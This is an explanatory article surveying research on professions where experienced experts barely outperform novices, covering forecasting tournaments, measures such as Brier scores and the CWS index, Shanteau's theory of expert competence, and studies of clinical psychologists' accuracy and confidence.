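# Professions where experts barely outperform novices

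## What it means for an expert to barely outperform a novice

In most skilled work, practice improves performance. Chess masters almost always beat club players, and tennis professionals easily beat beginners. But studies of clinical psychologists, psychotherapists, physicians, wine judges, political forecasters and fund managers have often found that long training and years of work add little or no measurable accuracy.

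Forecasting how conflicts end is a good example. In *The Ombudsman*, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2007) collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight real conflicts. These included a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria and a dispute between football players and management that was still unfolding, according to the publisher INFORMS's press release, *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. The experts forecast the parties' decisions correctly 32% of the time, compared with 29% for undergraduates and the 28% expected from random guessing.

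The three-point gap between experts and students could easily be due to chance, which would typically move such a gap by nearly six points in either direction if the forecasts were independent of one another. The experts may therefore be somewhat better than the students, or somewhat worse. The comparison with guessing is more certain. A true success rate much above 40% for the experts would be hard to reconcile with these results, and even 40% would be low for people who have spent their careers in the field.

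### Three claims that people run together

Results like these tend to lead to the loose conclusion that "experts are no good", which mixes up three claims: experts are no better than novices, they do not improve with years of work, and they lose to a simple formula. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose three banks ask their loan officers to predict which of 100 applicants will repay, give the same files to laypeople, and run them through a formula, meaning a fixed rule that combines the information mechanically. The numbers are invented.

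| Correct predictions out of 100 | Laypeople | Officers in their 1st year | Officers in their 20th year | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank | 60 | 55 | 65 | 52 |
| City Bank | 55 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| South Bank | 55 | 65 | 72 | 78 |

If North Bank employs equal numbers of new and veteran officers, its officers average 60, the same as laypeople. Yet they gain ten points with experience, and they beat the formula. Perhaps the training course teaches bad rules that experience slowly corrects. City Bank's officers beat both the laypeople and the formula, but stop improving when their training ends. South Bank's officers beat the laypeople and keep improving for twenty years, but still score below the formula.

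The City Bank pattern occurs in real professions. In *The Process-Performance Paradox in Expert Judgment* (1991), Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reviewed research on expert prediction and concluded that in some fields training improves prediction but professional experience does not. Hambrick's (1998) summary of their chapter gives two examples. In some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students outperform novices but not each other. Advanced medical students also spot lesions in abnormal lungs as well as full-time radiologists do.

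Academic rank may work the same way. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 314 economists and psychologists to forecast how hard people would work under 15 incentives, after showing them the results of three others. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. This is weak evidence about the effect of experience, because senior and junior academics also trained at different times and spend their time on different things. Only a study that follows the same people over the years can remove that problem.

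Some studies compare experts with both simple models and laypeople. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Sung, Tai and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments in which 86 and 120 teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts of measures such as life satisfaction and political polarization. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than either simple statistical models, such as the historical mean, or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. Scientists did better when they had expertise in the domain they were forecasting. A combined forecast is also harder to beat than a single layperson's, because the errors of 802 people partly cancel out.

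### Who counts as an expert, and who as a novice

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines expertise as domain knowledge, acquired through experience or training, that leads to reproducibly superior performance. Under that definition, an expert who does no better than a novice is a contradiction in terms. Many studies instead choose their experts by credentials, reputation or peer nomination. Such signs can mislead, and so can a person's skill at reasoning. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer, who may talk consistently and even eloquently about the stars while none of his predictions come true.

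Asking whether experts outperform novices only makes sense if experts are defined socially, as people whom others recognise as experts by their credentials, years of work or reputation, whether or not their measured performance is better. According to *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, such people are sometimes no better than novices even at tasks central to their field, like picking stocks and treating psychotherapy patients.

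Conversely, some top performers have no standing in the subject. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% in each year of a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The superforecasters included people from law, pharmacy and photography, and none was a specialist in the tournaments' subjects, which ranged too widely for anyone to master. So the gap between the average expert and the average novice can be close to zero even when the skill range, the distance between novice performance and the best human performance on the same scale, is much wider.

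The meaning of "novice" also varies, because it refers to whoever the experts are compared with in a given study, who may be a layperson, a student, a trainee or a new professional. The novices were undergraduates in Green and Armstrong's work on conflicts, but in a study of skin diagnosis that Larrick and Feiler describe, they were residents, who already have medical degrees. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* reports on a follow-up to the conflict study in which even the experts were students. The researchers compared 27 postgraduates at a naval school with 103 second-year students of organizational behaviour. The second-years scored 33% and the "experts" 31%, but few people would accept this as a fair test of experienced diplomats. Other things equal, the gap shrinks as the novices become better trained, so a small gap between a specialist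 and a resident means much less than a small gap between a specialist and a layperson.

### How researchers measure the gap

The simplest measure is the percentage of correct answers, as in the conflict study. Most of the literature uses something else.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If five judges with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years of experience get 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 cases right, in that order, the correlation between experience and accuracy is 1. If their scores are instead 64, 60, 68, 62 and 66, it falls to 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so 0.3 corresponds to 9%. A correlation does not measure the size of the gain, so scores of 60.0, 60.1, 60.2, 60.3 and 60.4 would also give a correlation of 1.

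*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether experts' reputations track their accuracy. In six workshops, 123 life-science experts rated their own and one another's expertise, then answered five to ten factual questions in their field. Self-ratings and peer ratings had a correlation of 0.85, even though some participants had heard only a one-minute introduction from each of the others. None of the correlations between ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the groups discussed the questions and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, where a negative correlation means that the more respected experts came closer to the truth.

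Reputation was probably slightly informative in these groups, though far less than the participants believed. The six published correlations, weighted by group size, average about −0.18 in each round. The workshops had between 13 and 25 people, and in a group of 20 a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the correlation was zero.

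The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If experts average 66 correct answers, novices average 63 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, a random expert would beat a random novice about 58% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, the same three-point difference would make d equal to 1, and the expert would win about 76% of the time. Researchers like d because it lets them compare studies that use different scales, but it always depends on how widely scores spread among the people in each study.

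Forecasts that come as probabilities need their own measures. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Larrick and Feiler cite weather forecasters as the model case: on the occasions when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. People in general are right only about 70% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Mellers and colleagues use the same word for something different, the distance between the numbers that a person attaches to phrases like "almost certain" and "almost impossible".)

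The Brier score rolls both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared error of probability forecasts: take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all forecasts. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0 and a permanent "50%" scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the errors for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.) Imagine ten days, three of them wet, and three forecasters:

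| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% every day | perfect | none | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% on five days, including all three wet ones; 0% on the rest | perfect | good | 0.12 |
| Cal | 90% on the same five days as Ben; 30% on the rest | poor | as good as Ben's | 0.21 |

Ann knows the climate but can't predict tomorrow's weather. Cal sorts the days as well as Ben does, but his exaggerated probabilities worsen his Brier score so much that it matches Ann's. The score alone would not show whether Ann or Cal has something to teach. For scale, Mellers and colleagues cite a comparison in which superforecasters' Brier scores were roughly 30% better than those of US intelligence analysts on the same questions, a difference like that between 0.20 and 0.14.

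Whether experts outperform novices can depend on how performance is measured. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler recount, information technology professionals gave more accurate estimates than undergraduates on questions about the professionals' industry, and narrower ranges around those estimates. But the two groups were about equally overconfident. In both, ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so less than half the time.

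### The predictability ceiling

Suppose everyone knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to call heads on every toss, which is right 70% of the time, and no amount of study will improve on that. Many people would find it more natural to call heads on 70% of tosses and tails on the other 30%, but that is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so an expert can beat it by at most 20 percentage points, and a novice can learn to do equally well with a minute of instruction.

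The 70% is a predictability ceiling, the best accuracy anyone could reach with the available information, because the rest of the outcome is chance. Brier scores have a matching limit. Someone who correctly says "70% heads" before every toss will score 0.21 in the long run, and nobody can sustain a better score. Over ten tosses, somebody in a large crowd will call nine or ten correctly by luck and look like an expert until the next ten tosses.

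In real work, how far experts can outperform others depends on whom they are compared with. Larrick and Feiler give the example of scouts who assess college players for American football teams. Scouts have real skill. The players whom teams rate higher and draft earlier tend to have better careers, and any team's staff could outperform a group of novices. But the teams do not differ reliably from one another in how well they choose, because they have all hired about the same expertise and the remaining differences between them are due to luck.

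Except for coins and dice, nobody knows exactly where the ceiling on accuracy is. A formula can help to find it, which is one reason to keep the claim about formulas separate from the other two. South Bank's formula gets 78 right using the same files as the officers. If that holds up on new applicants, the ceiling is at least 78, and the veterans' 72 is at least six points below it. When experts, laypeople and formulas all score about the same, as in the tournaments of Grossmann and colleagues, everyone may be close to the ceiling, or nobody may have found the information that matters.

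Besides a low ceiling, a poor opportunity to learn can keep experts close to novices. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that judging how far to trust a professional's intuition requires knowing how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the person had to learn it. Learning depends on outcome feedback, which is information about whether a judgement turned out right. A weather forecaster gets it within a day. Feedback is weak when it is delayed, noisy, partial or absent. A manager who hires staff, for instance, sees how the people he hired turned out but not how the ones he rejected would have done. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, likewise found that poor probability judgements are common among experts who lack background data or outcome feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau based his theory of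 which professions develop real skill on conditions like these.

The gap between novices and experts also matters for forecasting AI progress. If the gap is small, a steadily improving system will go from worse than a novice to better than any professional quickly and with little warning, though researchers disagree about how often AI systems cross human ranges that fast. Where the gap is small because the task limits how well anyone can do, a system that passes the best human can improve very little further.

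## Shanteau's account of which professions develop real skill

By the early 1990s, two bodies of psychological research on experts seemed to contradict each other. Decision researchers kept finding that experts make flawed judgements, partly because they rely on the same mental shortcuts as everyone else, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts outperform novices in nearly every aspect of thinking. According to one cognitive science estimate, a chess master can instantly recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Grand masters quickly spot strong moves that mediocre players often don't consider.

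Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that decision researchers and cognitive scientists disagreed about experts in general because they had studied different kinds of work, and that each group was right about the experts it had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who work on problems that don't change, such as physicists.

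In Shanteau's Theory of Expert Competence, an expert needs five things: enough knowledge of the field, the psychological traits that go with expertise, the cognitive skills to make tough decisions, the ability to use appropriate decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. Shanteau thought that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the task. A college admissions officer could know a lot about teenagers, reason well and choose sensible strategies, and still predict students' success badly because the task doesn't allow anyone to do much better.

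Kahneman and Klein name 21 occupations from Shanteau's review of the evidence. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

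Shanteau then looked for characteristics that separated the two kinds of work, and arrived at ten pairs:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| the material stays the same | the material changes |
| they make decisions about things | they make decisions about behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| problems are more predictable | problems are less predictable |
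| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is available |
| they can break the problem into parts | they can't break the problem into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

A grain inspector has most of the advantages in the left column. The sample doesn't change while she looks at it, she grades similar samples every day, and a laboratory can check her work. An admissions officer has to predict what a particular 18-year-old will do over several years, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. The pair about errors is the least obvious, but it may belong in the table because people who can admit their mistakes can also study them.

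### Testing experts when nobody knows the right answer

Weather forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual weather within days. Court judges cannot check their sentences this way, because nobody can look up the correct sentence for a burglar. In fields like this, researchers often assess experts by measuring reliability, which is how closely one expert's repeated judgements of the same case match, and consensus, which is how closely different experts agree on the same case.

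The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that consensus is a necessary condition for expertise. If two people disagree about a case with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Einhorn found sizeable differences among the diagnoses of three expert pathologists, which had an average correlation of 0.55.

A correlation like that limits how accurate a profession can be. If the judgments of two typical members of a large profession have a correlation of 0.55, the members' average correlation with the truth can't be higher than the square root of 0.55, about 0.74. It can be much lower, because members can share the same mistakes, such as a belief in bloodletting among doctors.

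Livestock judges are a harder case for Einhorn's argument. When expert judges rated the breeding quality of pigs, their average reliability was 0.96, but their consensus was only 0.50. Each judge had a stable method, and the methods differed. They agreed slightly less than Einhorn's pathologists did, yet livestock judges are on Shanteau's list of professions with real skill. Perhaps they wanted different kinds of pig. If one judge favours large litters and another fast growth, both can be skilled at finding what they want. But the advice a farmer gets still depends heavily on which judge the farmer hires.

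Reliability also varies widely between professions. Weather forecasters who see the same information on two occasions make almost the same forecast, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for stockbrokers is about 0.40, which would cap their accuracy at a correlation of about 0.63 even if they had no other faults. Wine judges often struggle to repeat their own scores when they taste the same wine twice. High reliability alone doesn't prove skill, though, because an astrologer could give the same wrong prediction every time and a livestock judge could give every pig the same score.

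David Weiss and Shanteau tried to close this loophole with the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, named for them and the statistician William Cochran. The index divides a judge's discrimination, meaning how differently they respond to different cases, by their inconsistency, meaning how differently they respond to the same case. Discrimination in this sense is broader than a forecaster's ability to separate events that happen from events that don't. The judge who gives every pig 60 points is perfectly consistent but shows no discrimination.

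Suppose three judges each rate three pigs twice on a scale from 0 to 100. Pig C is in fact the best and pig A the worst. The numbers are invented.

| Judge | Pig A | Pig B | Pig C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 40, 50 | 55, 65 | 70, 80 | 450 | 50 | 9 |
| Ed | 50, 60 | 55, 65 | 60, 70 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Fay | 80, 70 | 65, 55 | 50, 40 | 450 | 50 | 9 |

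Dora's average ratings for the three pigs are 45, 60 and 75, and her overall average is 60. The squared distances of the pigs' averages from 60 are 225, 0 and 225, which add up to 450. Doubling that total, because each pig has two ratings, and dividing by the number of pigs minus one gives a discrimination of 450. Each of her six ratings is 5 points from the average for that pig, so the squares add up to 150, and dividing by the three pigs gives an inconsistency of 50. Her index is 450/50, or 9.

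Ed is exactly as inconsistent as Dora, but he gives the pigs similar ratings. His index of 1 means his ratings of different pigs differ no more than they would by chance alone. Fay scores as well as Dora even though she ranks the pigs in the wrong order. A high CWS is therefore necessary for skill but doesn't prove it.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the CWS index on tasks that have right answers. Twenty college students estimated sums and products under time pressure and saw every problem twice. When adding two-digit numbers, one of the best students had an index of 16.84 and one of the worst had 1.24, so the weaker student's answers to different problems varied little more than repeated answers to the same problem. Over all the problems, the ranking by CWS correlated 0.46 with the ranking by accuracy. In a second experiment, 12 experienced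 golfers putted towards a target from nine spots, and the correlation was 0.68. The golf result is impressive because the researchers calculated the index only from how far the ball rolled, without using the distance to the target or the direction of the putt.

But consensus predicted accuracy better than CWS did in both experiments. Scoring people by how close they came to the group's average answer gave a correlation with accuracy of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. These tasks probably favour consensus, because most students can add and most golfers can putt, so the group's average is close to the truth. In a profession whose members share a mistake, the same method would give the highest scores to people whose answers were closest to the shared mistake. The samples were also small. With 20 people, an observed correlation of 0.46 could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero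 to 0.75.

The CWS index may be most useful for tracking people who are still learning. Weiss and colleagues cite a study of simulated air traffic control in which CWS scores fell as the researchers added planes. The scores also kept rising with training long after cruder measures, such as the number of accidents, had stopped improving.

### When experience teaches the right lesson

After several years of work, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that they agreed on most of the important questions about expert intuition. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Klein had long studied people with excellent intuitions, such as firefighting commanders.

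Their article describes how Kahneman started out, as a young man assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army with field tests and an interview. After each assessment, he was convinced that he knew how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each candidate.

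Researchers in Klein's tradition studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. The researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified warning signs, some not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a course for new nurses.

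Kahneman and Klein explain the difference with two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning there are stable relationships between signs people could notice and what happens next. People must also have enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A sick infant shows early signs, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. Kahneman's candidates may have shown few signs that predicted their behaviour in combat.

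An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bet wins more often in the long run, so players can learn to recognise it. At the other extreme, outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein give long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual stocks as examples. They reason that if public information could predict a stock's price, traders would already have used it and the price would reflect it.

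People can learn very slowly even in an environment with valid signs. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives the example of life insurance underwriters, who decide which customers to accept and usually wait many years for a claim. There are probably many useful signs of who will die early, but an underwriter may have retired by the time there is evidence about a decision.

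The psychologist Robin Hogarth described a more dangerous case, "wicked" learning environments, where feedback misleads. He contrasted these with "kind" environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful. One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who often suspected that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and the patients he suspected developed typhoid because he had infected them.

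The physician got frequent, fairly quick and unambiguous feedback, and it made him worse. Better records wouldn't have helped, because the patients whose tongues he didn't touch would have stayed healthy more often, which would have seemed to confirm his gift. People learn nothing useful in an unpredictable environment, but in a wicked one they can become steadily more confident in a false rule.

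This is one reason Kahneman and Klein advise against using confidence to decide whom to trust. People feel confident when the information in front of them fits into a consistent story, and flimsy or redundant information often does, so an experienced stock picker can feel as sure as an experienced nurse.

### Problems with the lists

Shanteau's account fits the evidence he reviewed, but he built it from that evidence. He sorted the occupations by how well experts performed and then looked for what distinguished them. Ten yes-or-no characteristics allow 1,024 combinations, and 21 occupations can cover at most 21 of them. Many of the characteristics also occur together. Work on physical things, for example, tends to be repetitive, predictable and easy to check, so the lists can't show which of these characteristics matter.

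Some of the characteristics, such as static material, are probably unnecessary. Shanteau lists test pilots among the successful professions, though an aircraft in flight is not static, and firefighters and neonatal nurses also deal with situations that change by the minute. Kahneman and Klein's conditions include predictability and feedback but don't require static material. Other characteristics may be results of skill as well as causes. Fields that understand their subject can build decision aids and objective tests, so having such aids may show only that somebody has already solved much of the problem. Some of an expert's accuracy may also come from the aids.

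Kahneman and Klein risk a similar circularity. They note that political experts in Philip Tetlock's research were no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, and infer that the task must be impossible. That may well be true of events decades away, but one group's failure can't establish it, because those experts may have missed something others would have noticed. The superforecasters' results show that some people can forecast some political questions with skill.

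Two professions on Shanteau's successful list are also questionable examples. Soil judges can fairly easily check their judgements against objective measurements, so the theory predicts that they should learn to look at the right things. Yet Shanteau's earlier research with Gary Gaeth found that expert soil judges paid attention to materials that were irrelevant to the categories they had to distinguish. Bolger suggests that those materials matter in other tasks that soil judges often perform, so they may have looked at them out of habit or to rule something out. Insurance analysts are also on the successful list, but Bolger uses life insurance underwriting as an example of work without usable feedback, though the term "insurance analyst" may cover quite different jobs.

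Splitting professions into tasks removes many of these problems. According to Kahneman and Klein, most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, a pattern they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts may be able to judge whether a company will succeed, but not whether its shares are underpriced, because that also depends on what other investors already know. In all these cases, the person has the same training and years of work for both tasks.

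Shanteau's 1992 list of poor performers included court judges, but Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) later argued in *Expertise of Court Judges* that researchers should analyse expert performance by the specific tasks a profession carries out. A judge might be skilled at ruling on evidence but unskilled at predicting which defendants will reoffend. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply, since knowing that someone is a psychiatrist or a judge is no longer enough to predict how well they will perform.

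Experts can also perform poorly because a study was badly designed. Bolger points out that many researchers tested only a handful of experts, chose them by reputation, or gave them artificial tasks. He cites a review of 25 studies of auditors and accountants, in which many familiar errors of judgement were smaller when the participants had more experience or the tasks resembled their everyday work. An occupation could therefore be on the wrong list because researchers tested its members on tasks they never do in their work.

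### Testing the predictions

A convincing test of Shanteau's theory would start with occupations in which nobody had measured experts' accuracy. Independent raters would score each task on the ten characteristics, and researchers would then measure how well experts did. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, attributed low competence to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. Their explanation resembles a shortened version of Shanteau's, but it comes from another review of existing research, so it isn't independent confirmation. Experiments that vary feedback directly are stronger evidence, but only about feedback.

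Even a perfect version of Shanteau's theory would not predict how far experts outperform novices, because his lists concern whether experts perform well, and novices may perform well at the same tasks. Bolger describes a study in which rated chess players were no faster than unrated players at noticing that a king was in check. Chess is a standard example of real expertise, but this task was so easy that the unrated players had already mastered it.

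*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* develops this idea, arguing that the gap between experts and novices should be largest when a problem is moderately structured and smallest at both extremes. If a problem is highly structured, a novice can follow the steps, and if it has almost no structure, expertise offers little help. In the paper's experiment, which used a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices did, and their judgements were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another. An expert advantage on such a problem fits the argument, though most other theories of expertise would predict it too.

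## Clinical psychologists: experience, training and confidence

Clinical psychologists are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, but their work includes several tasks: diagnosing patients, describing their personalities, predicting their behavior, and treating them. Researchers have studied the first three since the 1940s, usually by giving the same files to people with different amounts of training and counting how often each group is right.

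### Diagnosing brain damage from drawings

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published the best-known of these experiments in 1959. He used the Bender-Gestalt test, in which a patient copies nine geometric designs and a psychologist looks for distortions that might indicate brain damage. Goldberg showed three groups the drawings of 30 patients and asked which patients had brain damage. Fifteen did, and the other 15 had psychiatric problems but no brain damage. Four psychologists with doctorates were right 65% of the time, ten psychology trainees 70%, and eight secretaries 67%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

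The two-point gap between the psychologists and the secretaries is less than one drawing in thirty, and with only four psychologists, the study could easily have missed a true difference of several points. Still, the secretaries beat chance without any training, probably because shaky lines and missing pieces look wrong to anybody.

Goldberg also gave the drawings to a well-known authority on the test, who worked through them slowly and got 83% right. Someone whose true accuracy was 67% would do that well by luck only about 4% of the time, so the authority was probably better than the others. If so, the drawings contained more information than the staff psychologists were using.

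Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical detection of intellectual deterioration associated with brain damage*, used intelligence test records from 24 people, half of them with brain damage. Interns classified 63% of the records correctly, experienced clinicians 58%, and a formula 83%. The gap between the interns and the experienced clinicians is about one of the 24 records.

An older experiment found more evidence that experience helps. In Klehr's *Clinical intuition and test scores as a basis for diagnosis* (1949), 15 experienced clinicians read the test answers of 36 people, of whom 12 had schizophrenia, 12 had intellectual disabilities and 12 had neither. The clinicians did better than chance (a third correct), and graduate students did not. But one group can do significantly better than chance while another narrowly fails to, even if their scores are only a few points apart.

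### How much experience adds

Experiments this small can't show whether experience helps a little or not at all. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians, counting both education and clinical work as experience. More experienced clinicians were more accurate, with an effect size of 0.12. If scores follow a bell curve, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate about 53% of the time.

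Spengler and colleagues describe the effect of experience, a d of 0.12, as almost a 13% increase in accuracy. The figure probably comes from a common way of presenting small effects, which converts a d of 0.12 into success rates of 47% for the less experienced group and 53% for the more experienced one, and 53 is about 13% more than 47. The increase in correct judgements may be much smaller. If clinicians get 65% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a d of 0.12 is a gain of 1.2 points, or about one extra correct judgement in 83.

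The effect is small but seems to be stable. Spengler and colleagues found that it held up across several moderators, which are features of the studies that might make an effect larger or smaller. Education and clinical work were both positively related to accuracy. When researchers repeated the analysis with studies from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, they found an effect of 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26.

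An effect this small also explains why so many individual studies found no significant difference. The 75 studies averaged 61 clinicians each. A study comparing 30 experienced clinicians with 30 inexperienced ones would detect a true effect of 0.12 less than 10% of the time, and a study would need about 2,200 clinicians to detect it 80% of the time. A single study that finds no significant difference is therefore almost no evidence against a small benefit, though it counts against a large one.

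Like the comparison of full and assistant professors, most of this research is limited because it doesn't follow the same people through their careers. Veterans may have trained with an older diagnostic manual, which could hide some of what they have learned since. But if the least capable clinicians leave the profession early, the veterans will look better even if none of them has improved.

### Training helps more than years of work

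Most of the studies compare professionals with students or other professionals, not with laypeople. This matters because the psychologist Howard Garb, who has reviewed the research several times, concluded in 1989 that accuracy was related to training in mental health but generally not to experience after training. In studies that gave everyone the same information, he found that experienced clinicians were usually no more accurate than less experienced ones, and often no more accurate than graduate students. Similarly, City Bank's loan officers were better than laypeople but stopped improving after the training course.

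Trained people seem to have the clearest advantage when the file contains information that an untrained person can't interpret, such as results from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). This questionnaire has hundreds of true-or-false items and produces a profile of scores on different scales. An untrained person wouldn't know, for example, what high scores on the fourth and sixth scales mean. In a 1981 experiment by Aronson and Akamatsu that Garb reviewed, students used MMPI profiles to describe the personalities of psychiatric patients, and the researchers compared the descriptions with ratings based on interviews. The correlation was about 0.44 for advanced graduate students and 0.24 for undergraduates.

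The gap can be very large when the comparison group has no experience. Lambert and Wertheimer (1988) compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot and found an effect of 1.71, one of the largest in the 2009 meta-analysis. At that size, a random member of the experienced group would outperform a random member of the inexperienced group about 89% of the time. This is only one study, but it fits the idea that people learn most of what they will ever learn early in training.

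In *How Expert Are the Experts?*, J. Scott Armstrong (1981) took this idea to an extreme, claiming that expertise improves forecasts only up to a minimal level, which people can reach by taking an introductory course. He mentions a study in which participants read reports of people's personality traits and judged whether those people had homosexual tendencies. Psychologists with many years of experience did worse than students who had just read a paper on the subject. This is an odd task to base a general claim on, and the MMPI results suggest that for some clinical work the minimal level is well above an introductory course.

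Experience changes how psychologists judge, even where it doesn't make them more accurate. In *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, Ganzach (1997) found that experts judging the degree of pathology in mental patients gave more weight than novices to the most pathological information. An expert will therefore tend to judge a patient with one alarming sign and five reassuring ones as sicker than a novice would. Ganzach attributes the difference to professional socialisation. The habit may be sensible if missing a serious illness is the worst mistake a clinician can make, but psychologists could learn it from colleagues whether or not it makes their judgements more accurate.

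### Confidence without accuracy

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965) is the classic experiment on how clinicians' confidence changes as they learn more about a patient. The 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. They read a case study of a real man, referred to as Joseph Kidd, in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour, attitudes and interests, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would average 20% correct.

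| Stage | New information | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a few facts, such as his age and job | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | childhood | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | high school and college | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | army service and later life | 28% | 53% |

The judges went from slightly to badly overconfident, while their accuracy hardly changed. The psychologists were not significantly more accurate than the students. The judges also changed fewer answers at each stage, so the new material mostly made them surer of what they already thought.

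Oskamp used only one patient, Kidd, whose history perhaps had little to do with the questions. That could explain why accuracy stayed flat, but then the judges should have noticed they weren't learning anything useful.

Across many studies, confidence is a slightly better guide to accuracy than Oskamp's experiment suggests. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative correlations, so the true correlation may be a little higher. A correlation of 0.15 is still low, and would mean that only about 55% of clinicians with above-average confidence are also more accurate than average.

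The correlation shows that confident clinicians are right slightly more often than hesitant ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that confidence is better calibrated than researchers had assumed, but a correlation can't show calibration in the strict sense, because it would stay the same if every clinician added 20 points to their stated confidence. The relationship was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements, as Oskamp's judges did. A psychologist who sees the same patient every week is in a similar position.

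Clinicians can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Lindsay (2005) asked neuropsychologists to estimate patients' IQ before an illness or injury (premorbid IQ). Experienced clinicians were no more accurate than novices, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The clinicians agreed well in their estimates, but they overestimated the correlation between education and IQ. Two colleagues who share this belief will tend to confirm each other's estimates, and both may become more confident.

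### Why confidence grows anyway

The simplest reason experience barely improves clinicians' judgment is that they rarely find out whether they were right. A patient who stops coming may have recovered, found another therapist or got worse, and the clinician usually doesn't learn which. Personality descriptions are even harder to check because often no later event would prove them wrong. Ruscio (2006) contrasts this with Scrabble, where some players study and practice so much that finding a near-optimal play seems effortless. A Scrabble player learns the score of every move immediately and can go back afterwards to look for a better one.

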